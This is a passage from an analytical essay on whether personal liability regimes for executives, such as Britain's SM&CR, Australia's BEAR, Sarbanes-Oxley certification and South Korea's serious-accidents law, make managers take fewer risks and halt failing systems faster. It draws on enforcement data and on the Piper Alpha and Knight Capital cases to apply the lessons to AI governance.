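Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) after a series of scandals, including banks charging customers for services they never received. It applied to the largest banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. Each bank had to register its directors and senior executives as "accountable persons" and specify what each was responsible for. These people had to act with care, be open with the regulator and take reasonable steps to prevent problems that would threaten the bank's soundness. When the government announced the regime, Money Management reported that banks would have to hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay, or 60% for a chief executive, for at least four years. An executive who failed in her duties could lose some of that pay, and the regulator could disqualify her from the industry. The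 Financial Accountability Regime replaced BEAR for banks in March 2024 and began covering insurers and pension funds a year later.

*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combines a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. It concludes that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, which made them more diligent about managing risk. Sheedy's slides on the project show that 18 of the 41 interviewees were accountable persons, so the other 23 interviews allowed some check on what executives thought of their own behaviour.

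On deferral, Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR* quotes them as reporting that accountability had an empowering effect, "so decisions get made, problems get resolved". If that is right, clearer responsibilities helped people act by removing doubt about whose decision it was, and fear of punishment may have mattered less. That would be good news for AI developers, because a company can clarify who may stop a system without waiting for a new law.

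But executives' own accounts are weak evidence that they became more diligent. Few would tell an interviewer that the regime had taught them to protect themselves and leave problems alone. Something other than the regime may also have caused the changes they described. The Hayne royal commission, a public inquiry, spent 2018 exposing misconduct at the same banks on live broadcasts, and its final report in February 2019 led to resignations at the top of one of the largest. That could have frightened executives more than any accountability statement. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) describes the regime as working "for now".

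The financial penalty in BEAR is easier to enforce than a fine because the bank already holds the deferred bonus, so nobody has to collect money from an executive who may have spent it. But the bank makes the initial decision whether to withhold the bonus, and it may be reluctant to punish an executive for a decision that its chief executive supported.

### No clean test of the British regime

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the SM&CR on how much risk British banks take. The evidence is mainly what people in the industry say about it. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, and Oxford Law Blogs (2024) summarises an interview study that concluded the regime had made senior managers take more responsibility.

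The regime's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to every bank on the same day, 7 March 2016, leaving no British bank for comparison. Banks elsewhere are an imperfect substitute. PA Consulting lists no equivalent regime for the European Union as a whole or the United States in a comparison that appears on the Swiss finance ministry's website. But Britain voted to leave the EU less than four months after the regime began, which changed the outlook for British banks far more than for French or American ones.

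Pay rules also changed in the same period. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* examined pay at six major British banks from 2014 to 2019, when limits on bonuses and requirements to defer them were also meant to discourage recklessness. If a researcher found that those banks had become more cautious, it would be hard to tell whether their managers feared the regulator or had less to gain from taking risks. Banks were also raising more capital and separating their high-street business from investment banking.

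Researchers might learn more from the regime's staggered introduction. Firms regulated only by the FCA did not join until December 2019, so researchers could compare newly covered fund managers, before and after that date, with fund managers in groups the regime already covered. But the pandemic disrupted financial markets three months later, leaving little time to observe the regime's effect under normal conditions.

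### Sworn accounts and the stock market

An SEC order gave researchers in the United States an unusually precise date to study. On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom revealed its fraud, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate or explain why they could not. Most had until 14 August to respond. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, which had its own certification requirements, while companies were still preparing their responses.

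Three groups of researchers studied share prices using event studies, which compare a share's actual return with the return expected from the market's movement that day. If a share normally rises 1% when the market rises 1%, but rises 1.5% on such a day when its chief executive swears to the accounts, its abnormal return is 0.5%. A positive abnormal return would suggest that investors took the oath as good news.

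The studies reached different results. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied the large companies covered by the order and found that certification drew essentially no market reaction, whether or not companies met the deadline. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found positive abnormal returns for bank holding companies after they certified. Chang and three colleagues also found gains for certifying firms, along with a narrower gap between traders' buying and selling prices for their shares, which suggests that investors worried less about trading with better-informed people.

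All three assume that the news arrived on the day a company filed its statement. But investors had known the deadline for weeks, and they could guess that almost every company would sign, and which troubled ones might not. The price might have moved earlier, or not at all, even if the oath was valuable. The weeks before the deadline were also among the most volatile of the year, so larger price movements could easily have hidden a small effect.

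Hirtle's result may differ partly because outsiders find banks hard to value. She found larger gains at more opaque banks, where investors would learn more from an executive's oath. The same could apply to a frontier developer, whose models outsiders cannot inspect. But a rise in the share price would show only that investors believed the signature, not that the executive had behaved differently before signing. The 2002 oaths also covered reports that the companies had already published.

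### From accounting tricks to real cuts

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied US companies from the late 1980s to the years after Sarbanes-Oxley to see what managers did once the Act had passed. Their findings are less favourable to executive certification. Managers can make profits look higher by changing accounting estimates, which is known as accrual-based earnings management, or by changing how they run the business, which is known as real earnings management.

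Suppose a manufacturer is going to miss its profit forecast by $5 million. Its finance chief could raise this year's profit by that amount just by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. Or the company could cancel $5 million of research and maintenance. The second method is usually legal and leaves the accounts accurate, so the chief executive and finance chief can sign them honestly, but it may harm the company more.

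Accounting manipulation rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002 and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased after it. Managers seem to have replaced some of the accounting manipulation that the law made risky with real earnings management, which it did not cover.

The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods, so its conclusion holds only if nothing else explains the change between them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, the surviving auditors became stricter, and Sarbanes-Oxley created a new body to inspect them. Any of these could have made accounting manipulation harder, even if no executive worried about signing the accounts. Researchers also cannot observe manipulation directly. They estimate what a company's accruals and spending would normally be and treat any difference from the actual figures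 as suspicious, though some of it will have innocent causes.

Whatever the cause, substitution is a serious concern for any law about halting AI. An executive personally liable for running a system past a shutdown condition might replace it with a slightly altered version that the condition did not cover. She could then truthfully certify that she had shut down the original.

### Prison for chief executives in South Korea

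South Korea has a law much tougher than a certification requirement. *Initial decisions on the Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (Hwang, 2024) describes the Act, which has been in force since 27 January 2022. If a worker dies because the person in charge of a business neglected duties to manage safety, that person faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. The duties include identifying hazards, providing a safety budget and checking that the people responsible for safety do their jobs.

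The Act first applied to businesses with at least 50 employees and was extended in January 2024 to those with five or more. The delay allows a rough comparison between larger and smaller businesses, which most national laws do not. The table shows how many deaths the labour ministry investigated because the employer might have broken safety law.

| Deaths at | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
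| Larger workplaces (covered from January 2022) | 248 | 256 | 244 | 250 |
| Smaller workplaces (mostly covered from January 2024) | 435 | 388 | 354 | 339 |
| All workplaces | 683 | 644 | 598 | 589 |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 19% at smaller workplaces, where the Act did not yet apply, and by less than 2% at larger ones, where it did. Looking only at the total could have led someone to credit the Act with saving 85 lives a year. When the 2023 figures came out, Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reported that the government itself was cautious in interpreting them.

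The comparison also has problems. Small businesses knew that the law would soon apply to them and may have prepared for it. The ministry classifies construction sites by project value instead of number of employees, and a slump in small building projects would reduce deaths without making anyone safer. A single accident can also distort a year's figures. A fire at a battery factory in June 2024 killed 23 people, more than the change in either row that year.

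The extension to smaller businesses also brought no obvious improvement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) reported 457 deaths in the first nine months of 2025, up from 443 a year earlier. According to the ministry's breakdown, deaths rose by 26 at smaller workplaces and fell by 12 at larger ones. The Korea Times (2025) took the new data as evidence that tougher punishment alone had not reduced deaths.

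That reading may be too harsh, since deaths might have risen further without the Act. A modest benefit would also have been hard to detect at first. Asia Business Daily's *80% of Companies with Major Accidents Last Year Applied Legal Grace Period* counted 671 workplaces with serious accidents in 2020, of which only 132 had 50 or more employees. If the Act had prevented a fifth of the accidents at those larger workplaces, the national total would have fallen by only about 4%, a drop that could happen in an ordinary good year without the Act.

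*While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%* (Kim, 2026) reported that total deaths in the first quarter of 2026 were the lowest on record, despite the rise in manufacturing. In September, *One in Two Fatal Industrial Accident Victims Works in Construction* (Financial News, 2026) said that construction deaths were declining after the Act and heavier inspections. It is hard to know how much the threat of prison contributed to these improvements. *South Korea sharpens labour and safety enforcement in 2026* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) said that the government was adding many labour inspectors that year, and an inspector who finds a missing guard rail can prevent a fall whether or not the chief executive fears prison.

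### What Korean courts punish

The first convictions came in April 2023. One chief executive received a suspended sentence. Another, who ran a steel company where a heavy plate had crushed a subcontractor's worker, went to prison for a year. In August 2025, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, reviewed the law and found that most investigations were still open and that courts had suspended most of the prison sentences. A month later, a trial court sentenced the head of the battery company to 15 years.

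The law is therefore harsher on paper than in practice for most executives. In the threshold model, S could be very large, but q was low and punishment came years after the accident. If a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one, South Korea may have chosen the less effective combination. The disappointing figures would then be stronger evidence against liability that courts seldom enforce in full than against personal liability in general.

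A decree that accompanies the Act also requires companies to have a manual for stopping work and evacuating people when danger is imminent. This is unusually close to a duty to prepare for a decision to halt. But Bizhankook's tally of the breaches that courts cited in guilty verdicts mostly covers other duties, and none of the grounds it lists concerns a failure to stop work. The most common breaches were failing to set up a procedure for finding and fixing hazards (24 cases) and failing to set standards for evaluating safety managers (22). Six cases involved the safety budget.

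Prosecutors probably find a missing procedure easier to prove than a late decision. They can check whether a document exists, but to show that a manager should have stopped a machine an hour earlier, they would have to reconstruct what she knew and when. This gives companies an incentive to produce documents. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that everyone on site was busy with paperwork to protect the chief executive. The complaint is anecdotal, but it fits the threshold model's prediction about paperwork.

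Dissatisfaction with the Act's results has led politicians to propose additions to it. *South Korea proposes amendments to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (Aoki, 2026) describes a bill introduced in February 2026 that would require companies to submit the results of their own inspections, particularly where serious accidents have already happened. Another proposal would strengthen the role of honorary safety inspectors who continuously check worksites for hazards (Financial News, 2026). Both are meant to get warnings noticed earlier, which the threat of punishing a chief executive achieves only if she looks for them.

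### Fewer launches and slower halts

The banking studies are reasonable evidence that people take fewer risks when they will reliably lose their own money if they fail. The evidence is weaker where punishment is uncertain and depends on proving fault, as it does under most accountable-executive regimes. Even a strong effect on risk-taking would not show what happens once a system is running.

Suppose a company launches ten AI systems a year, each with a 10% chance of going badly wrong, and takes five days to stop one that does. Its customers suffer an average of five days of harm a year. A new law then makes an executive personally liable. She becomes more cautious and launches only six systems a year, but she takes seven days to stop a bad one because stopping it would draw attention to her approval of it. Average harm falls to 4.2 days a year. A statistician measuring average harm would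 record a 16% improvement, even though the company now takes 40% longer to stop a bad system.

Bank failures, workplace deaths and misleading accounts all depend on how many risks people took, how often those risks went wrong and how quickly somebody intervened. To measure the speed of intervention separately, a researcher would need to know when the first warning arrived and when the activity stopped. Public records rarely include these dates.

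Algorithmic trading may be an exception. British trading firms have needed a kill function and real-time alerts since January 2018, so their logs should record how long they took to cancel orders after an alert. The SM&CR already covered the banks among them, but many independent trading firms joined only in December 2019. If the independent firms then began cancelling orders faster relative to the banks, personal liability would be a plausible reason. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, and the FCA would have to ask for the logs, because firms do not publish them.

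## What enforcement records and surveys show

An executive weighing a penalty against the consequences of a halt has to estimate how likely the penalty is. Ten years of British cases suggest that a senior manager whose area goes badly wrong will probably not be fined, though she may first spend years under investigation.

### Ten years of British cases

The two regulators keep separate counts, and some of their figures cover only senior managers while others cover everyone subject to the conduct rules. Much of the detail comes from replies to freedom-of-information requests.

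From March 2016 to September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations involving a senior manager. It noted that the regime at first covered only 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, then expanded to 546 insurers in December 2018 and about 48,000 other firms a year later. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported 26 investigations into individuals since January 2016, of which 16 were still open. Most of the cases the PRA had finished concerned breaches of older rules.

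About seven years into the regime, the consultancy Bovill obtained an updated FCA count of 64 investigations and one enforcement action, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. A later FCA reply, *Reference Case Number* FOI11771, covers 2022 to late 2024. The FCA closed 32 investigations into senior managers in that time and gave outcomes for 30. Of those 30, two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 in no formal action.

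The broadest count comes from a consultation paper the FCA published in July 2025. The compliance firm Ocorian reports that by then the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of its conduct rules by staff of any rank, and had imposed eight fines, six of them with bans. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025), citing the same paper, reports that 22 investigations were still open, so roughly one in ten completed investigations led to a fine.

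| Period | Who is counted | Investigations opened | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to September 2020 | Senior managers (FCA) | 34 | – |
| January 2016 to 2020 | Individuals (PRA) | 26 | 16 still open |
| January 2022 to late 2024 | Senior managers (FCA) | 24 | 2 fined or censured, 28 closed without formal action (some opened earlier) |
| March 2016 to July 2025 | Anyone under the FCA's conduct rules | 98 | 8 fined, 6 of them also banned; 22 still open |

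The FCA has since become a little more active. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reported seven new investigations into senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives, but suggested that they probably worked at smaller firms. In the year to March 2026 the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7 million. These totals cover all its enforcement work, including insider dealing cases, and the FCA did not say how many of the 18 were senior managers.

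In May 2020 there were 69,805 approved senior managers, according to the FCA. If the number stayed about the same, roughly one in 8,000 came under investigation each year from 2022 to 2024. But most managers never preside over a serious failure. The threshold model uses the chance of punishment after serious harm, which must be higher, and nobody publishes that figure.

As a rough illustration based on these outcomes, suppose the executive in charge of the payments agent expected the FCA to investigate her if the agent did serious harm, and to punish her in 2 cases out of 30. If punishment would cost her £1 million and a needless halt £200,000, she would stop the agent only if she thought the chance of serious harm was above 75%.

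But an investigation can itself be a punishment. Ashurst found that the 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average. A compliance specialist quoted in City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* said long investigations can jeopardise careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and legal costs may exceed any fine. If being investigated cost the executive £150,000 in lost earnings, her threshold would fall from 75% to 48%.

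Long investigations burden careful and careless managers alike, which is unfair. They may still encourage managers to order halts, because the surest way to avoid an investigation is to avoid the disaster. The FCA is now trying to finish cases faster. If it succeeds, it will treat innocent managers better but weaken the deterrent, so it would have to punish more guilty managers to keep the same effect.

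### What managers have done to get punished

Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, is the best-known person to face enforcement under the regime, and both cases against him concerned his personal conduct. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising someone it had hired, and Staley tried to find out who wrote one of them. The FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018, the only enforcement action in the regime's first seven years, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*.

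The second case concerned a letter that Barclays sent the FCA in 2019 about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA decided that Staley had recklessly approved misleading statements in the letter, and in 2023 it announced a £1.8 million fine and a ban from senior posts. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to such decisions, upheld the ban in 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

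The regulators did not have to prove in either case that Barclays had broken a rule in an area Staley managed, which the duty of responsibility would have required. The first case is still relevant to halt decisions, because a chief executive who tries to identify the author of an anonymous letter makes people less likely to write another.

Several later cases were also about candour. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the bank BancTrust, £99,600 for not telling the regulator about an American investigation into him and the freezing of his Venezuelan bank accounts. He has challenged the decision. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend towards action against senior managers who fail to disclose important information. Such action could indirectly speed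 up some halts, because a manager who has to tell the regulator about a problem will then find it harder to ignore.

Far fewer cases have concerned how someone ran a business. The law firm Linklaters identifies the PRA's fine on TSB's former chief information officer as the first for breaking one of the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers. According to A&O Shearman, the second case about whether a senior manager took reasonable steps was against Iain Hunter, who had run Wyelands Bank. Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of chief executive, finance director and head of risk. The PRA set out separately what it expected of him in each role, and A&O Shearman concluded that one senior manager will seldom be solely responsible for control failures.

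Both cases relied on the conduct rules. The duty of responsibility, which was meant to be the regime's main innovation, does not seem to have produced a published case of its own. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) observed in March that the industry was still waiting for an instructive case. Regulators may prefer the conduct rules because these do not require them to prove first that the firm broke a requirement.

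The FCA may bring more cases about management. In late 2024 it had 23 open investigations into senior managers, and it classed three as mainly about "senior manager failings" and three as about systems and controls. Seven were mainly about honesty, integrity or reputation, and most of the rest involved matters such as fraud or misleading statements.

Latham & Watkins report that the FCA's list of factors that make enforcement action more likely includes failing to put things right promptly after supervisors have raised significant concerns. But the FCA has indicated that it will not rush to punish firms that are trying to get things right in developing areas, including AI. An executive running an AI system should therefore expect some leniency over an honest mistake, but less if she ignores a warning from the regulator.

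Nobody appears to have been prosecuted under section 36, the offence of making a decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors have had few opportunities to use it, because hardly any sizeable British bank has failed since 2016. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank had to be rescued in March 2023, but its troubles began with its American parent.

### The record of Sarbanes-Oxley

American prosecutors have rarely used section 906, and usually alongside broader fraud charges. The first chief executive they charged under it was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, and several testified against Scrushy. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005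 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

In 2009 an Alabama judge in a lawsuit on behalf of shareholders found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. This finding is compatible with his criminal acquittal because a civil court needs less proof. The two results illustrate how hard it is to convict the person at the top when the offence depends on what he knew. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to crimes including signing a false certification and received 27 months in prison.

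A small number of cases under section 906 is weaker evidence that executives face little risk of punishment than a small number under the British regime. Prosecutors can charge an executive who lies about the accounts with securities fraud or wire fraud, which carry comparable or longer sentences. Many executives who signed false reports therefore went to prison without a section 906 conviction. Prosecutors can also use the certification in those cases as evidence that the executive had read the report.

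The SEC was slow to start using section 304, which takes back bonuses and profits on shares. Its first settlement with an individual came in December 2007, more than five years after the Act passed. The settlement, with William McGuire, the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, was worth about $468 million and concerned backdated share options. In 2009 the SEC went further and sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any part in the company's accounting fraud. It sought more than $4 million, and in 2011 he agreed to repay $2.8 million.

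Jenkins could not defend himself by pleading ignorance, which had worked for Scrushy. Section 304 is therefore closer to the double liability that bankers once faced, which economists have found more convincing as a deterrent. But the SEC still chooses whether to bring a case.

### An empty threat or a quiet success

A low number of British cases could mean that managers have little to fear, or that they behave well because they are afraid and supervisors use the regime to fix problems before anyone needs punishing. Latham & Watkins write that the regulators acknowledge the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. But the consultancy Bovill argued in Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR* that the low count was no sign of deterrence, because the FCA had closed so many investigations without action.

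Bovill's argument is inconclusive because the totals do not show why investigations ended without enforcement action. The manager may have taken reasonable steps, as the regime requires, or the regulator may have been unable to prove its case or have chosen a weak one.

There is some evidence that the regime works through supervision. The PRA describes its approach as led by supervision rather than enforcement. In its letters after important meetings, it increasingly asks firms to name the senior manager who will deal with a particular risk. In a 2019 internal survey, around 70% of its supervisors thought the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The need for approval may also keep some people out. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, so some of those 98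 candidates had probably learned they would fail.

When the FCA wants something stopped, it usually deals with the firm. In the year to March 2026, firms accepted 321 voluntary restrictions or other requirements on their business. In one case, an outside review found weak controls against financial crime, and the firm agreed to stop taking on new customers until it had improved them. The FCA can also change the terms of a senior manager's approval without the manager's consent, which would be a direct way to make a named person act, but it did not do so in that year or the year before.

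Firms don't seem to use the regime much against their own senior managers either. They must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts. The PRA called the number modest.

One reason may be that the consequences are too severe. AFME and UK Finance's *PRA Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2021), a response from two trade associations, reported a belief that some firms will not hire anyone whose reference mentions a breach. Other firms, fearing that the employee will sue, might then leave breaches out of references or count only very serious conduct as a breach. Colleagues may also be reluctant to report conduct that could end someone's career.

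Serious failures have also continued. The FCA fined 16 firms a total of £179 million in the year to March 2025 and seven firms £122 million in the following year. These fines suggest that deterrence has been incomplete, although some of the misconduct may have been old, and a firm can break a rule even when its managers took reasonable steps.

The FCA could help tell the two explanations apart by publishing, for each firm it fined, whether it identified and investigated the responsible senior manager, and why it closed the case. The low count would be reassuring if most of the managers had taken reasonable steps. The threat would seem much weaker if the FCA had rarely investigated them, or had found fault but dropped cases for lack of proof.

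Researchers could also study what other managers did after an unexpected penalty. If heads of technology at other banks began delaying risky system changes after the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, that would suggest they took the threat of a fine seriously.

The PRA could run a better test of whether naming a manager speeds up fixes by choosing at random which minor problems need a named manager and recording how long firms take to fix each one. It already asks firms to name a manager for some problems, but probably for the serious ones, so simply comparing them with other problems would mislead. The random test would measure the effect of naming managers more than the effect of punishing them, but the same records could show which managers had waited for a second reminder.

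### What firms told their regulator

In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager responsible for overseeing the regime at each firm and the other to the unit that ran it. The table shows the main results alongside one from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that surveyed bank and building society staff, and one from a 2023 FCA and PRA discussion paper.

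| Survey | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, 2020 | Has the regime meaningfully changed behaviour in the industry? | 117 senior managers overseeing the regime | 94% said yes, for the better |
| PRA, 2020 | The same | 119 units running the regime | 96% said yes, for the better |
| PRA, 2020 | Has it become easier for your firm to hold individuals to account? | 119 units | 94% said at least occasionally |
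| PRA, 2020 | Has risk aversion in the industry changed? | 120 units | Half said it had increased |
| Banking Standards Board, 2016 and 2019 | Do senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong? | Staff at member firms | 58% agreed in 2016, 66% in 2019 |
| FCA and PRA discussion paper, 2023 | Has it become easier for firms to hold staff to account? | Respondents to the paper | 57% said yes, according to Ocorian |

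The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious about a survey of the firms it regulates. Managers may expect their answers to affect how supervisors see them, and they have little to gain by criticising a law they are supposed to carry out. Those who answered the first part of this survey were also personally responsible for making the regime work at their firms, so saying that it had changed nothing would have been close to reporting their own failure.

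The PRA also had a stake in the result because it had helped design the regime, and it both chose the questions and wrote up the answers. The 94% of firms that found it easier to hold people to account include those that found it easier only occasionally. The 2023 result is much lower, perhaps because that year's question had no such middle option or because different firms replied.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. That is a minor problem, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite well and 86% of those invited replied. Whether respondents were frank is a bigger concern, because all the practitioners Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous, given how sensitive the subject was. People who will not discuss the regime under their own names with a journalist are unlikely to be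 frank with the PRA.

The staff survey is better evidence, since employees have less reason to flatter their bosses or the regulator. The increase of eight percentage points in three years is encouraging, but a third of staff still did not agree that their leaders took responsibility. The mix of firms surveyed also changed over that time, and banks were trying to improve their reputations for reasons other than the regime.

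### Caution and paperwork

Firms complained about caution and paperwork even while praising the regime. That makes the complaints somewhat more credible than the praise, though firms had an interest in persuading regulators to require less of them.

Some of the firms that reported more risk aversion in 2020 attributed it partly to uncertainty about what they had to document. Managers who do not know what evidence of reasonable steps will satisfy the regulator may collect too much, or avoid decisions that would need it. AFME and UK Finance also said that some managers were reluctant to appoint people without directly relevant experience, in case the appointment looked unreasonable. This could be a problem with AI, because the people who best understand a system may never have worked in a bank. The two groups also complained that regulators kept asking firms to add new risks to statements of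 responsibilities, which had become too detailed to be practical. The extra detail makes it harder to use a statement to find out who can stop a particular system.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation* (2025) reported similar views in the replies to its 2023 call for evidence. Respondents broadly agreed that the accountability framework was good for Britain, but many complained about its cost. Many also wanted to remove some roles from certification, including roles in algorithmic trading, because they said these posed no material risk to the firm. The algorithmic trading example is surprising, because a faulty algorithm can lose money quickly.

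Replies to the 2025 consultation followed the same pattern. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2025), which represents customers, also supported the idea of the regime but criticised what it had become.

### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys seems to have asked managers whether they had stopped an activity, or how long they waited before stopping it. The nearest question in the PRA's survey was whether people were making decisions at the right level of seniority. Of the firms that replied, 93% thought so, and the others reported a tendency to pass decisions too far up. This form of deferral was apparently uncommon, but the replies came from the firms' units that run the regime, which might not hear about a decision that a manager left for two weeks.

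The question about risk aversion is hard to interpret for the same purpose because the survey did not record what firms had become more cautious about. A risk-averse manager might stop a doubtful system at once, or might leave it running because stopping it would be a conspicuous decision attributed to her.

About 94% of surveyed firms thought the regime had improved handovers between managers, but only 47% thought it had improved their whistleblowing procedures. Both processes affect whether warnings reach the right person. Firms may have found it easier to pass on what a departing manager knew than to get junior staff to speak up.

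Simmons & Simmons report that in 2025 the industry members of a cyber security group convened by the FCA thought senior managers handle a live incident more confidently if they have rehearsed one and tested who decides what. This is plausible, and a firm could act on it without any threat of punishment, but it is an opinion rather than a measured result.

A more useful survey would ask senior managers about the last time they suspended a product or system, including when they first heard of the problem, when they gave the order, and what they were waiting for in between. It would ask the engineers and complaints staff below them the same questions, since they may remember an earlier date. An independent body would have to collect the answers and keep them from regulators, because a manager who admitted to a month's delay would be giving them evidence against herself.

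## What happened when a named person could have stopped

Nobody has run that survey, but investigators and companies have reconstructed several failures in enough detail to answer some of its questions. In five of them, people saw signs of trouble before the worst harm, and somebody could have stopped the activity or refused to start it. Two of the five involve OpenAI's models, and the others happened on oil platforms, at a stockbroker and at a bank.

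### Pumping oil towards a burning platform

At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by the American company Occidental. Pipelines linked it to two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. Both sent oil into the line that carried Piper's oil ashore, and kept producing while Piper burned. The disaster killed 167 men.

The law required every platform to have an offshore installation manager, who was responsible for safety on board. Parliament had created the post in 1971, after a drilling rig collapsed in the North Sea, so it is an early example of naming the accountable person in advance. According to btw.media, the operators of the linked platforms controlled shutdown on their own installations, and Piper's manager had no direct control over them.

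Piper sent out a distress call within minutes, but Claymore's manager kept producing oil for about an hour while he consulted Occidental's office in Aberdeen. He did not obviously need permission to stop, though popular accounts say he was waiting for it. However, his statutory duty concerned the safety of his own platform, and the fire was on Piper. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought the senior staff on both platforms were unprepared for such an emergency.

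Stopping would have reduced their employers' production, and Occidental seems to have cared a great deal about that. Steve Rae, who survived the disaster, told a National Academies workshop that Piper would normally have shut down for three to six weeks in the summer of 1988 while engineers tested its safety valves, but that demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider it. A manager at Claymore probably knew that his superiors would disapprove of an unnecessary halt.

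An earlier halt might not have saved many lives. IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261* puts the rupture of the gas pipeline to Tartan at about 22:20, only 20 minutes after the first explosion. Another gas line burst at about 22:50, and the one to Claymore at about 23:20. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large amount of fuel in these pipelines. Stopping the oil would have given the fire less to burn, but it would not have emptied the gas lines. This is a poor excuse for the managers' delay, because they could not have been sure of it at the time.

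Piper's own manager, who died that night, never ordered an evacuation. The government told Parliament that, in Cullen's view, significantly fewer men might have died in the living quarters if someone had given them instructions (Hansard, 1990). The law made clear who should decide on each platform but had not prepared those people to decide quickly.

Cullen also criticised Occidental's managers for not looking for problems. Piper had a permit system to stop one maintenance job from endangering another. He found that the company took a lack of complaints about this system as a sign that all was well (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Under the SM&CR, a senior manager who did the same would struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

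### A signature and a runaway program

In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to American stock exchanges. A broker must have controls that block erroneous orders and keep its trading within preset financial limits. It must regularly review whether these controls work, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. An AI law would need something closer to this certificate than to a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, because the certificate covers the controls on an automated system rather than the accuracy of a company's accounts.

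Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation by the company but accepted it was a drafting error. The chief executive had not noticed the error and believed he was certifying what the rule required. Eight senior employees had already signed sub-certifications in a report with a similar mistake.

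The reviews behind the signature were a bigger problem than its wording. Staff had mostly listed the controls Knight had and checked that these worked, without considering what would happen if the program that sent orders to the exchanges malfunctioned. They had been warned in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million because it was still using data from a weekend test. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other programs could send mistaken orders too.

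In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that ran the order program but missed the last one. On 1 August, starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the resulting error. Staff did not usually read messages of that type, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders repeatedly, without counting the ones it had already filled.

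Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and they could not tell where the trades were coming from. Technicians looked for the fault while the program stayed connected to the market. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the opening, it had traded 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million.

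Disconnecting the program at 9:35 would have lost Knight some business and annoyed its customers, but that was trivial compared with what it stood to lose by leaving the program running. Nobody seems to have kept it connected to avoid those consequences. The technicians were trying to repair the system, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to give up and disconnect it. A kill function of the kind European rules later required would have made disconnection easier, but somebody would still have had to decide to use it.

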